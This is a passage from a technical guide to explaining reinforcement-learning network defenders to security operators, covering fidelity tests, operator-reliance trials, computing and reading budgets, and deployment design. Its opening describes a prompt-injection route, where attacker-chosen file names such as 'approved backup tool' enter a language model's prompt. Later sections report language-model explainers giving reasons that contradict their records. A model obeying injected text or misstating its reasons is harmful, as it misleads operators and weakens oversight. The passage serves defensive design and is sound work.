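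A grounding check wouldn't necessarily help. If an attacker names a malicious program "approved backup tool", that name goes into the record, which then supports the claim that an approved backup tool was running. The main safeguard is to keep text from outsiders out of the prompt wherever possible. Software can replace each file or account name with a neutral label such as "file 3", then show the original next to the explanation, marked as text from the log. Where the language model needs the original words, the software should shorten them and mark them as data, although this only reduces the risk.

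The language model should also be unable to approve actions, change the record or close a ticket. An attacker's text in the prompt could then at most mislead an operator, who can still check the original log entries. If the language model is itself the defender, the same text could stop it from isolating the workstation.

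## Testing fidelity and operator reliance

An explanation can fail by giving the wrong reason for the defender's action, or by giving the right reason and still leading an operator to approve a mistake. An engineer working alone can test for the first failure with a copy of the policy and some recorded observations. Testing for the second requires human participants and costs much more, so it makes sense to discard explanations that don't match the policy before any operator reads them.

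### Hiding and revealing inputs

The simplest fidelity test is to hide the inputs named in an explanation and measure how far the probability of the action falls. Hiding almost anything may disturb a policy, so the engineer also hides the same number of randomly chosen inputs and checks how often they cause a drop at least as large. If an explanation is based on two of the 13 hosts in CAGE 2, she can test all 78 possible pairs. If the named pair causes the largest drop, that is evidence that the explanation is faithful. A pair that ranks 40th is no better than a guess. AIRS's fidelity measure makes a similar comparison for time steps.

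For the retrained workstation policy, hiding the credential alert lowers the probability of isolation by 0.65, compared with an average of 0.37 for hiding one input at random. An explanation that names the alert therefore passes the fidelity test, while one that names business hours fails because hiding that input slightly raises the probability.

This test is not very informative about ablation scores, because ablation itself works by hiding inputs. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), which tested explanations of four DQN agents, left out the hiding test for this reason and used an insertion test. An insertion test starts with every input hidden, reveals them from most to least important, and measures how quickly the output recovers. For the workstation, revealing the alert, then the connection, then business hours gives probabilities of 0.40,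 0.90 and 0.85, which average 0.72. The average over all six possible orders is 0.52, so the explanation's ranking does much better than a random one.

The results of both tests depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a hidden input. The Atari tests used black, which resembles the background in most of the games. For a network defender, it's worth repeating the test with a different baseline from the one used to compute the attribution scores, because an explanation that passes only with its own baseline may mostly reflect that choice.

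### Randomizing the network's weights

Some explanations look the same whatever the policy has learned. For example, a tool might always list the credential alert first because an engineer gave it a high severity rating. To detect this, an evaluator can replace the policy's weights with random numbers and run the tool again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the policy learned.

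*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test with a simple example. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights must change the explanation. For a neural network, the test randomizes all the weights at once, randomizes the layers one after another until all are random, or randomizes one layer while the others stay fixed. The last version can show that an explanation does not depend on a particular layer.

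The Atari benchmark ran these checks on 1,000 states per game. It also compared the two maps with one map's signs reversed and kept the higher similarity, so that a method couldn't pass just because its signs had flipped. An engineer with only three inputs needs many random networks, because there are only six possible rankings and each random network has a one-in-six chance of matching the original by luck.

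The same test works for language-model explanations. The engineer builds an evidence record from the randomized policy and has the language model explain the same action. If the new explanation is still that the defender isolated the workstation to stop credential theft, that reason probably came from the language model's general knowledge. Passing the test doesn't make an explanation accurate, because a tool with a bug that swaps two inputs would also give different results for different weights.

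### New seeds and altered situations

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. If an engineer keeps the policy fixed and changes only the seed used to sample Shapley values or generate text, and the main reason the tool gives changes, the tool is too unreliable to show an operator. If she instead retrains the defender from a new seed, she gets a different policy, which may respond to other evidence. A different explanation is then not a failure, but it does limit a statement such as "our defender relies on database connections" to one trained copy.

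*XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, measures stability as well as fidelity. Stability is easy to achieve without fidelity, since a tool that always gives the same reason is perfectly stable. The stability check in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests the policy's ranking of actions, so passing it does not show that the explanation is stable.

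The most demanding fidelity test is to predict the policy's actions in situations it hasn't encountered. Someone who has read only the explanation writes down what the defender will do if, for example, the database connection comes before the credential alert. The engineer then runs the policy and counts the correct predictions. She should compare the result with the score from always predicting the most common action. One of Nyberg and colleagues' policies waited on 94 percent of steps, so always predicting "wait" would score 94 percent. The test set should contain roughly equal numbers of each action, including pairs of similar situations in which the policy acts differently.

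Results from simulated robots show why such predictions need checking. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), a distracting object reduced two agents' performance by the same amount, more than 70 percent, even though one agent's saliency map strongly highlighted the object and the other's barely did. Someone relying on the maps would have expected the object to do more harm to the agent whose map highlighted it.

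The tests apply somewhat differently to each kind of explanation:

| Test | Attribution | Reward parts | Text | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide or change what the explanation names | Hide high-scoring inputs, or reveal them in order | Remove a part from the sum and check whether the action changes | Rerun the policy for each stated cause | That the action was right |
| Randomize the weights | The scores should change | The values should change | The stated cause should change | That the original explanation was accurate |
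| Use new seeds | Repeat the sampling | Retrain and compare the parts | Generate the text again from the same record | That the stable answer is true |
| Predict altered situations | Predict from the ranking | Predict from new weights on the parts | Predict from the written reason | That the prediction holds for other kinds of attack |

Reward parts should also be tested against simulated outcomes. In the workstation example, isolation had a security value of −2. An engineer could start a simulator from the same situation a thousand times, isolate the workstation, let the defender continue, and average the discounted security rewards. If the average is −6, an operator who took the −2 as a forecast would badly underestimate the risk, even though the defender did use −2 in its choice.

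### Designing a trial with operators

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people do with an explanation, since ratings of confidence or understanding reveal only opinions. *XRL-Bench* adds that human ratings can favor persuasive explanations, because people like simple ones. Researchers running a trial should still ask about trust, since operators may abandon a tool they distrust, but they need to compare the answers with the operators' decisions.

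The trial has to include cases in which the defender acts wrongly and cases in which it wrongly waits. If every proposed isolation is justified, the best strategy is to approve everything, and the most persuasive explanation scores best. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes two kinds of error people make with automation: following bad advice (errors of commission) and missing problems the automation didn't flag (errors of omission). Approving the isolation of a healthy machine is an error of commission, and overlooking an intruder because the defender chose to monitor is an error of omission.

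Studies of operator reliance should vary the fidelity of explanations separately from the correctness of the defender's actions. If the defender wrongly isolates a host, a faithful explanation might show that it reacted to a nightly backup login, which would help the operator reject the action. An unfaithful explanation might cite credential theft and hide the mistake. Testing both kinds of explanation on right and wrong actions would show whether fidelity improves operators' decisions, which the tests against the policy can't establish.

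People who have not read the explanations should decide which actions are right. Banstola and colleagues note that their analysts couldn't independently judge the Companion's accuracy, because its reasoning had influenced them. The analysts also chose which alerts to bring to it. In a trial, researchers should assign cases at random and record whether each person opened the explanation, how long the decision took and how demanding it felt.

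### A trial of 100 actions

Suppose operators review 100 proposed actions, of which 80 are right. These invented results compare their decisions with and without explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted, of 80 | 68 (85%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong actions accepted, of 20 | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| All actions accepted | 76 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 82 |

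Correct decisions are right actions accepted plus wrong actions refused, which gives 68 + 12 = 80 without explanations and 76 + 6 = 82 with them. A vendor could truthfully report that acceptance rose from 76 to 90 percent and that accuracy improved, even though the operators also accepted nearly twice as many wrong actions.

With explanations, operators wrongly refuse 8 fewer actions but wrongly accept 6 more, so the explanations do harm overall if a wrongly accepted action is more than 8/6, or about 1.33, times as harmful as a wrongly refused one. An organization might consider wrongly isolating a hospital server far worse than a short delay in isolating a spare laptop. If an intruder is near the customer records, it might consider the delay far worse than an unnecessary isolation.

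The explanations raise acceptance of right actions by 10 percentage points and of wrong ones by 30. They therefore increase the number of correct decisions only when right actions outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one. If only 60 of the 100 actions were right, correct decisions would fall from 75 to 69.

For comparison, a language-model triage system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) took 16 automatic containment actions a day in a response simulator, 2 of them against harmless activity. If a defender were wrong that often, operators with the acceptance rates in the invented trial would make about 87 correct decisions with explanations and 82 without. Reinforcement-learning defenders may be wrong much more often, especially on a network that differs from their simulator.

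Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate an operator's ability to tell right actions from wrong ones from her general willingness to accept. It assumes that each action gives her an impression of how justified it is, and that she accepts when the impression is strong enough. It also assumes that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong actions. Her ability is then

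d′ = z(share of right actions accepted) − z(share of wrong actions accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Without explanations, d′ is 1.04 + 0.25 = 1.29. With them, it is 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12. The explanations didn't help operators recognize mistakes, and nearly the whole change comes from greater willingness to accept. Operators whose ability had stayed at 1.29 would have accepted about 13 wrong actions once they accepted 95 percent of the right ones, and these operators accepted 14.

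A real trial of this size would be too small to support firm conclusions. If all the decisions are independent, the 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −9 to +13 percentage points, and the interval for wrong actions accepted runs from about 1 to 59. Adding operators would narrow these intervals, but 20 wrong actions would still cover few of the mistakes a defender can make. Researchers can include more wrong actions, but too many would make operators unusually suspicious.

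### Saliency maps and reward bars

Early evidence suggested that attribution can help people notice a bad policy. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched two agents play Breakout, one of which had learned to rely on hint pixels added to the screen. After watching without saliency maps, 67.7 percent thought this agent was following the ball. After watching again with the maps, 67.7 percent identified the hint pixels. But the study had no control group that watched twice without maps, and the clue was a visible mark on the screen.

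Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran a more careful comparison in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Their 124 participants were mostly students, and none had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four objects to attack at each decision. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw a form of reward decomposition (bars showing the six parts of the agent's action values), some saw both, and a control group saw neither. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was an enemy, and measured how the values changed.

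At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Participants who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but those who saw only one did not. With the groups pooled, participants who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

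Better descriptions didn't consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group did worse than random guessing. At three decisions, the control group was the most accurate and the group with both explanations was the least. At one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything on the screen.

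Having both maps and bars also added more time at every decision than the sum of what each added alone. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together, although everyone had at least 8 minutes per decision. An operator with one minute would probably have to choose between maps and bars.

The reward bars did reveal a flaw that wasn't visible in the game. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its allies even when it attacked enemies, because its value estimates reflected the random actions it had taken while exploring in training. Only 8 participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. A similar flaw could make a network defender overestimate the penalty for disrupting work, which an engineer would want to know even if it rarely changed the defender's actions.

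Anderson and colleagues randomized whole sessions rather than individuals, so people in the same session may have been more alike than the statistics assume. They also didn't ask participants to accept or reject an action, so the results can't show whether maps or bars would help an operator stop a defender from wrongly isolating a machine.

### Reward bars and policy summaries

Septon, Huber and colleagues, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities. They recruited participants online and kept 127 for a driving simulation and 159 for Pacman. Each participant saw several agents trained with different priorities. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the rightmost lane. For each pair of goals, participants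 chose which one the agent prioritized or answered that it prioritized them equally.

The researchers compared four conditions, which differed in whether they included reward bars and in where the examples of an agent's behavior came from. The examples came either from Highlights, which selects moments when the choice of action matters most, or from a random sample of moments.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both environments. Highlights helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve answers overall. The combination may help when an agent's priorities are close. For the driving agent with rewards of 8 and 5, people answered correctly 55 percent of the time with both, 44 percent with bars and random moments, 26 percent with Highlights alone and 18 percent with random moments alone. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions with bars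 overlap, so the 11-point difference between them is weak evidence that adding Highlights helps.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited reward bars unusually well, because the bars directly showed what people had to infer. People with bars also looked at still images, while people without them watched short videos, so some of the difference in results may come from the image format.

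People with reward bars performed better than people with Highlights alone but didn't report more confidence or satisfaction. In the driving study, ratings were about the same in every condition, so a researcher who collected only ratings would have missed the main finding.

These studies cover attribution and reward components, but no published trial seems to compare both with language-model explanations for security operators. Such a trial would need the same cases for every group, a single defender so that differences in policy couldn't affect the results, and a control group that saw only the proposed action. If one group read a language model's text and another saw only the evidence record behind it, comparing their decisions would show whether the wording itself has an effect.

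### How security staff respond to wrong advice

Microsoft has run the strongest test so far of overreliance among security staff, although it concerns phishing emails, not a network defender. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The control group worked without the AI agent. The second group saw the agent's verdict and could open a short rationale, and Bono told them how accurate the agent was. The third group saw the emails in the order the agent had put them in, without knowing that an AI system was involved.

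The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. He reversed the verdict on certain emails and attached a rationale that fitted the new verdict. This table compares how often the first two groups agreed with each kind of verdict:

| Agent's verdict | Control group | Group shown verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 48% | 54% |
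| Harmless, and right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, but wrong | 17% | 46% |

When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the control group. They also agreed with the agent much more often than the control group did when it correctly called an email harmless. The invented trial showed roughly the same pattern. For the harmless verdicts, d′ was about 1.34 in the control group and 1.18 in the group shown the agent's advice, so the advice seems to have made analysts more willing to agree without making them better at spotting mistakes.

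Bono concludes that analysts didn't accept the malicious verdicts without checking them, because their agreement with wrong malicious verdicts rose by only 6 points, which wasn't significant. But each analyst saw only one email with such a verdict, and with about 50 people per group, the data are consistent with anything from a 13-point fall to a 25-point rise. The analysts spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails than the control group, which is better evidence that they were still investigating.

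He also takes the result as support for letting the agent close emails it judges harmless, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. This saves a lot of time and accounted for 78 to 87 percent of the measured productivity gain. But if the agent misses 20 of every 100 malicious emails, analysts shown its advice would still catch about 11 of the 20. If the agent closed those emails automatically, all 20 would be missed, so the case for automatic closing depends on the time saved.

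A network defender's equivalent of a "harmless" verdict is a decision to keep monitoring. An operator who sees a reasonable explanation for waiting may be less likely to look for an intruder, and no approval request will prompt her to check. The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the rationale, because the analysts who saw it also saw the verdict. It also tested Microsoft's own product on emails with planted errors, which may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

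The experiment by Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, provides less evidence on this question. Participants changed their first judgment on 12 percent of alerts when shown a confidence display and on 23 percent when shown a confidence bar and rationale. Rajhans calls the reversals made with a rationale "justified", but the measure counts any change of mind, and the results don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

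Time pressure could make wrong advice more damaging without making people follow it more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment. That rate was about the same under time pressure, but the errors appeared larger. The 7 percent figure understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right.

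In a pilot deployment by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, a team of 11 analysts had access to a tool that showed Shapley-based scores for suspicious files. Analysts opened explanations for 2 of the 9 alerts they escalated before the new tool arrived and 2 of the 8 afterwards. The tool was in a separate program from their main dashboard, and some analysts had missed the training. Only one answered the survey about trust. The pilot was too small to detect a modest effect on accuracy, but it shows that a laboratory trial in which everyone reads the explanations may overestimate the effect of explanations at work.

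### Reducing overreliance

Security practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* ranked overreliance as a greater concern than language models inventing facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated advice) appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Laboratory results may therefore not apply to an operator who is held accountable for an outage.

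According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the system's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This supports the requirement to link each reason to its log entry. Long text may increase overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people believed plausible written explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes offering supporting explanations only when users' trust is low, so that they don't dismiss good advice. A security center would need to measure operators' trust reliably during the shift, and the explanations could still persuade operators to accept a wrong action.

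Researchers can also ask operators to decide before they see the defender's choice. This forces operators to consider the evidence and gives researchers a first judgment to compare with the final one. Singh and colleagues warn that such methods can make people too ready to reject advice, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust AI.

For the workstation, deciding first would take up part of the operator's minute on every case. An organization could require operators to decide first only for actions that interrupt a lot of work, and for a random sample of the times the defender waited. The sample would help the organization estimate how many intrusions operators miss when the defender doesn't raise an alarm.

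## Choosing a method and running it in a security operations center

Even an explanation that passes every fidelity test takes computing time to produce and an operator's time to read. A defender can make thousands of decisions a day, so an organization must choose which ones to explain, by which method and when. The right choice depends on who trained the policy, how soon an action must run and how much harm it can do.

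### The methods side by side

Attribution has two columns in this table because scoring inputs and scoring time steps have very different requirements. The reading times are assumptions.

| | Input scores | Step scores | Reward parts | Language-model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work before deployment | Group the inputs, choose a baseline | Collect episodes, train a second model | Split the reward, retrain the defender | Build the evidence record and the checks |
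| Computation per decision | 14 to 400,000 policy runs | One pass of the second model per episode | One pass of the value network at most | One or more language-model calls |
| Delay | Under a second to hours | Until the episode ends | Almost none | A few seconds |
| Access to the policy | Running it on altered inputs | Recorded observations and rewards | The reward and the training process | None beyond the evidence record |
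| Fidelity limit | Scores depend on the baseline and blur joint effects | The second model only approximates the reward | A PPO policy can disagree with the values | Errors in the record, plus new ones |
| To redo for a new policy | Scores and tests | The second model | Nothing separate, but test again | Tests, and the record if its fields change |
| Reading time | 10 seconds | Several minutes | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |

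Input scores take little preparation because the trained policy doesn't change. AIRS also leaves the policy unchanged, but its second model has to learn from many episodes. Splitting the reward takes more work because the defender must learn a value for each part. With a language model, most of the work is supplying accurate information for it to write about.

Training a defender to be explainable can add much more computation. Phan and Bauschert's DeepXplain runs 100 optimization steps to explain each graph. Its training rewards explanation confidence, so it probably has to repeat those steps for every decision it scores.

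The time needed to compute input scores varies widely with the number of altered observations. Hiding each of CAGE 2's 13 hosts in turn takes 14 runs with a fixed baseline, while a sampled Shapley calculation can take 400,000. A DQN with separate heads computes its reward parts while choosing an action, so displaying them takes almost no extra computation. Step scores are available only after an episode ends because they depend on its outcome. The narrative accounts for 60 percent of the total delay in SENTINEL-RL because a language model produces text one token at a time.

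Access matters most for a purchased defender. A customer can compute input scores only if the vendor lets her run the policy on altered observations. Highlights needs action values, and Yu and colleagues point out that developers don't always release these with a policy. Normally only the developer can split the reward. A language model is the easiest method to add, but if the record contains only the state and the action, the reasons it gives will be guesses.

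A language model can also misreport a good record. In the error analysis of DeepFaith by Phan and colleagues, the reason given for the action didn't match the record in 7.5 percent of reports, if the published rate is per report. At that rate, operators reading 100 reports a day would see seven or eight wrong reasons.

When the policy changes, AIRS has to be retrained because the new policy produces different episodes. Training the new policy also produces its reward parts. The assumed 30 seconds for reading text fits DeepFaith's average report of 130 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Step scores take longer to read because the reader has to look up what happened at each step.

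### A daily budget

Suppose a defender makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are disruptive, such as isolating or rebuilding a machine. In the other 9,900, it keeps monitoring or changes a logging level.

By default, Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package samples 2,048 subsets of the inputs plus two more for each input, or 2,074 when the inputs are 13 hosts. For each subset, it runs the policy once per background case, using that case's values for the hidden inputs. With 2,000 subsets and 200 background cases, explaining one decision takes 400,000 policy evaluations.

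The time needed to compute an explanation depends mostly on how the software calls the policy. Shah and colleagues trained a defender with two layers of 64 units. A network of that size, with CAGE 2's 52 inputs and 145 actions, needs about 17,000 multiplications per evaluation, or about 7 billion for the 400,000 evaluations in an explanation. An ordinary processor can do this in about a second if it works in large batches. In SENTINEL-RL, the policy runs as a separate service that takes 0.04 seconds to answer, so 400,000 calls made one after another would take 4.4 hours. If hiding an input also meant encoding the login graph again, the total would be 10 hours.

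A language-model report with 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs $0.018 at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, which are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), a study of systems that combine several language models, notes that users can't switch off this model's reasoning and that Anthropic bills the hidden reasoning tokens as output. A thousand reasoning tokens would add $0.02, more than doubling the cost of a report. If the checking software also rejects a quarter of all attempts, an accepted report takes 1.33 attempts on average and costs about $0.051.

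| Daily total | All 10,000 decisions | 100 disruptive decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluations | 4 billion | 40 million |
| Computing time in batches | 2.8 hours | 100 seconds |
| Computing time, one call after another | 5 years | 18.5 days |
| Reports at $0.018 | $180 | $1.80 |
| Reports with reasoning and rewrites | $507 | $5.07 |
| Reading at 30 seconds each | 83 hours | 50 minutes |

The main constraint is the time analysts need to read the explanations. Reading 83 hours of explanations a day would occupy more than ten analysts for a full eight-hour shift. If an analyst's time costs $50 an hour, 30 seconds of it costs 42 cents, about 23 times the basic price of the report.

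The other sources of delay are easier to reduce. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a guide to one version of the software, suggests grouping inputs, using fewer background cases or subsets, and running on several processors. RAPIDS offers a version for graphics processors. Seldon advises checking how much the scores vary before deploying a version with fewer subsets. Its software also switches to a different regression method when it samples less than a fifth of all possible subsets. That would happen if CAGE 2's 52 bits were scored separately, but not if they were grouped by its 13 hosts. This method can set small scores to exactly zero, which an engineer could easily misread as proof that the policy ignores an input.

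Language-model prices change often, so budgets should be based on the current list. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 would write all 10,000 reports for $4.50, excluding reasoning tokens, though it might make more mistakes. Anthropic also charges half price for batch jobs, which suit reports for later review but not decisions due within a minute.

Having a language model investigate the incident itself costs far more. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that respond to intrusions, an average run cost $0.12 with MiniMax M2.5 and $38.81 with GPT-5.4 Pro. Both used about a million input tokens per run. In the benchmark, the expensive GPT Pro models didn't perform better in proportion to their price.

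### What to explain at once, on request or in review

With this budget, the organization can explain the 100 disruptive decisions as they happen. For the rest, it can save the evidence and compute an explanation only when somebody asks. A CAGE 2 observation and the probabilities of 145 actions take up less than a kilobyte, so storing 10,000 decisions a day takes about 10 megabytes, even with labels and times. Records that include whole login graphs would be much larger. The organization can leave step scores and patterns across many episodes for a review.

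The 50 minutes of reading won't be spread evenly over the day. If an attack triggers 40 isolations in ten minutes, one operator would need 20 minutes just to read the explanations. The software should group actions that have the same cause and show them in a single prompt, while letting the operator exclude a machine such as the hospital pharmacist's.

Explaining only disruptive actions would leave the defender's missed attacks unexamined, because those are among the 9,900 quieter decisions. Reading a random sample of 20 quieter decisions takes ten minutes a day, but if one in a thousand is a mistake, the sample will include one only about every 50 days. It makes sense to also review cases in which the defender nearly chose isolation. Vallabhaneni and colleagues use a similar rule, sending a decision to a person when the policy's probabilities are spread too evenly across the actions. The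 random sample is still necessary, because neither rule would catch a policy that is confidently wrong.

### A selection procedure

Four questions narrow the choice:

1. Is the policy a purchased black box? If nobody can run it on altered observations, show what the defender observed and did, and don't state a reason. If the vendor provides a way to run it, use reruns with inputs hidden.
2. Can anyone change the reward? If so, split it into named parts the next time the defender is due for retraining. If not, ask the vendor for the reward in writing.
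3. How fast must the action run? If the attack could spread before an operator has read an explanation, the defender may have to act first.
4. Can the organization reverse the action, and how much harm will it have done by then?

The written reward is useful even without any other access. Shah and colleagues' defender is penalized 0.20 points for isolating a vehicle and nothing for monitoring it. During an active attack, monitoring allows 8 points of damage per step, and isolation allows 1. Counting only that step, and assuming the traffic is either an attack or harmless, isolation is the better choice once the chance of an attack passes 0.2/7, or about 3 percent. Without running any attributions, a customer who read this in a vendor's documents could expect the defender to isolate many vehicles unnecessarily.

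The answers about speed and reversal work together:

| | An operator has time to decide | The action can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Little lasting harm | Ask for approval if the action is disruptive | Act, explain at once, and undo the action unless an operator confirms it |
| Serious lasting harm | Require approval and a second look at the evidence | Take a milder action first, then ask |

In the workstation example, the defender might isolate the machine immediately but wait for approval to rebuild it, since rebuilding could destroy files and evidence.

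Vallabhaneni and colleagues also sort actions by whether someone can reverse them. Their design attaches an undo script for each proposed action to the ticket, and first tests the action in a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as quarantining the only working name server. They classify ending a login session as reversible and disconnecting a host as irreversible. A host is technically easy to reconnect, but if a pharmacist couldn't fill prescriptions for an hour while it was disconnected, reconnecting it doesn't undo that delay. An organization should therefore classify actions by the harm they do before someone reverses them, which depends on the machine and the time of day.

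The paper is also inconsistent about approval. One passage allows reversible containment to run automatically once a language model has checked the evidence, while another requires a person to approve any change to the network's configuration. An organization adopting such a design has to decide in writing which rule applies before the first incident.

### Logs, versions and updates

To reproduce an explanation later, an engineer needs the policy, the random seed, the number of samples, and the versions of the attribution software, background recordings, prompt, language model and checking software. The log should include all of these, along with when the explanation appeared, who opened it and what that person decided.

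The security operations center should store each language-model explanation exactly as the operator saw it. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* reports that neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Haiku 5.5 accepts custom sampling settings, so users cannot turn off the variation between answers. The same prompt may produce different wording next month, and the company may have withdrawn the model by the time an auditor asks about the explanation.

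SENTINEL-RL uses an append-only log, meaning that software can add entries but not change old ones. One passage describes the log as recording the exact state of the network, and another mentions a hash of the state, which is a short code computed from the data. A hash can show that nobody has altered a saved observation, but an engineer can't recover the observation from it, so a log that kept only the hash would make it impossible to rerun the decision.

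Vallabhaneni and colleagues run the policy as a separate service, so a new version can run alongside the current one without acting. An engineer can test a new explainer in a similar way, by running the old and new versions on a few hundred saved decisions, reviewing every case where the main reason changed, and repeating the fidelity tests before operators see the new one. It's best to update the policy and the explainer on different days, so that engineers can tell which update changed an explanation.

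Refreshing the background recordings changes the baseline, which changes the scores even when the policy stays the same. Old tickets should therefore keep their original scores.

### Data leaving the organization and access rights

An evidence record can contain employees' names, the addresses of important servers and a description of an attack in progress. Sending it to an outside language model gives the provider information about the network's weak points. Before using such a service, the organization should find out how long the provider stores prompts and who can read them. Anthropic charges 10 percent more to process data only in the United States, which would raise the basic daily cost from $180 to $198, but the data would still leave the organization.

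A local model avoids this and may be fast enough. At SENTINEL-RL's 3.78 seconds per narrative, one machine could write 100 reports in about six minutes and 10,000 in ten and a half hours. The small models in the DeepFaith tests had slightly lower grounding scores, so an organization using a small model should probably keep the reports short and check them more strictly.

Explanations could also help an attacker. Someone who can run the policy on altered observations can keep changing them until the policy no longer chooses isolation, then plan an intrusion that produces the same observations. The organization should therefore limit the rerun tool to the few people who investigate the policy, and log each query. Tickets are often widely read, so they should contain the main reasons but not the full list of scores. The explainer needs permission to read logs and run a copy of the policy, but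 not to carry out actions.

### When an explanation fails or two disagree

If the attribution software times out or the language model's text repeatedly fails its check, the screen should show the action, the original log entries and the words "no explanation available". A missing explanation must never count as approval, and it shouldn't prevent the operator from approving an urgent isolation.

The number of rewrites needs a limit. Three attempts take 11 seconds at SENTINEL-RL's speed, and all three can still fail. If each attempt failed a quarter of the time, independently of the others, this would happen in 1.6 percent of cases. The true rate is probably higher because the attempts use the same record and model. After the second failure, the software can use a fixed template instead.

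Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe a switch that returns their whole system to simple rule-based logging in under a minute. The explanation layer should have a separate switch. Otherwise, an engineer who finds false explanations would have to either leave them on the screen or turn off the defender.

Two explanations that seem to conflict may describe different aspects of the same decision. Input scores might show that the database connection mattered most, while the reward parts show that the defender isolated the workstation for the sake of security, and both can be true. If two sampled Shapley calculations put the alert and the connection in a different order, the engineer can use more samples. If the order still differs, she should check whether the calculations used different baselines.

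For the remaining conflicts, rerunning the policy is usually the best test. The software should remove any stated cause that a rerun contradicts. If a PPO policy and its action values favor different actions, a tier 3 analyst should investigate. Nobody should ask the language model to reconcile the explanations, because it could write a convincing account of how both were right.

### A combined design for the workstation

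Isolating the workstation is disruptive, so the operator gets an explanation as soon as the defender proposes it. The design assumes that the organization controls the PPO policy and has trained separate action values for each part of the reward.

| Part | When it appears | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | Immediately | The proposed action, the machine, its user and the operator's choices |
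| Reruns with inputs hidden | Within about a second | The alert and the connection together led to isolation, and without the alert the defender would have monitored |
| Reward parts | Within about a second | Compared with monitoring, isolation gains 7 points for security and loses 3 for availability and 1 for action cost |
| Outside facts | When the lookups finish | Whether the calendar lists an authorized test |
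| Language-model text | After about four seconds | A short account that joins the events into one story |
| Step scores and replays | In review | Whether earlier isolation would have protected the customer records |

The reruns can cover all eight combinations of the three inputs, so they don't need sampling. With 200 background cases, this takes only 1,401 policy evaluations, because the combination with nothing hidden needs one and the other seven need 200 each. The operator gets exact results for these inputs and this baseline, with far less computation than sampled scores for all the hosts would need.

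The reward parts explain why a defender that had noticed the alert and the connection would accept the interruption, which the reruns can't explain. The reward parts also give the operator a reason to disagree. If the user is a pharmacist in the middle of a shift, the operator can tell that a loss of 3 points for availability is too small. Checking the calendar might settle the matter without the reward parts or the reruns.

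If nobody answers within a minute, the defender could isolate the workstation for 15 minutes and notify a tier 2 analyst. This gives an intruder less time while limiting the harm of a false alarm. An organization whose defender raises many false alarms might reasonably have it keep monitoring instead.

The language model adds the least to this decision, because a template can state two causes and one tested change. It becomes more useful when the tier 2 analyst has to hand over an investigation with dozens of events across several machines. An organization with a small budget should start with complete logs and the reruns, add reward parts when it next retrains the defender, and add the language model last.
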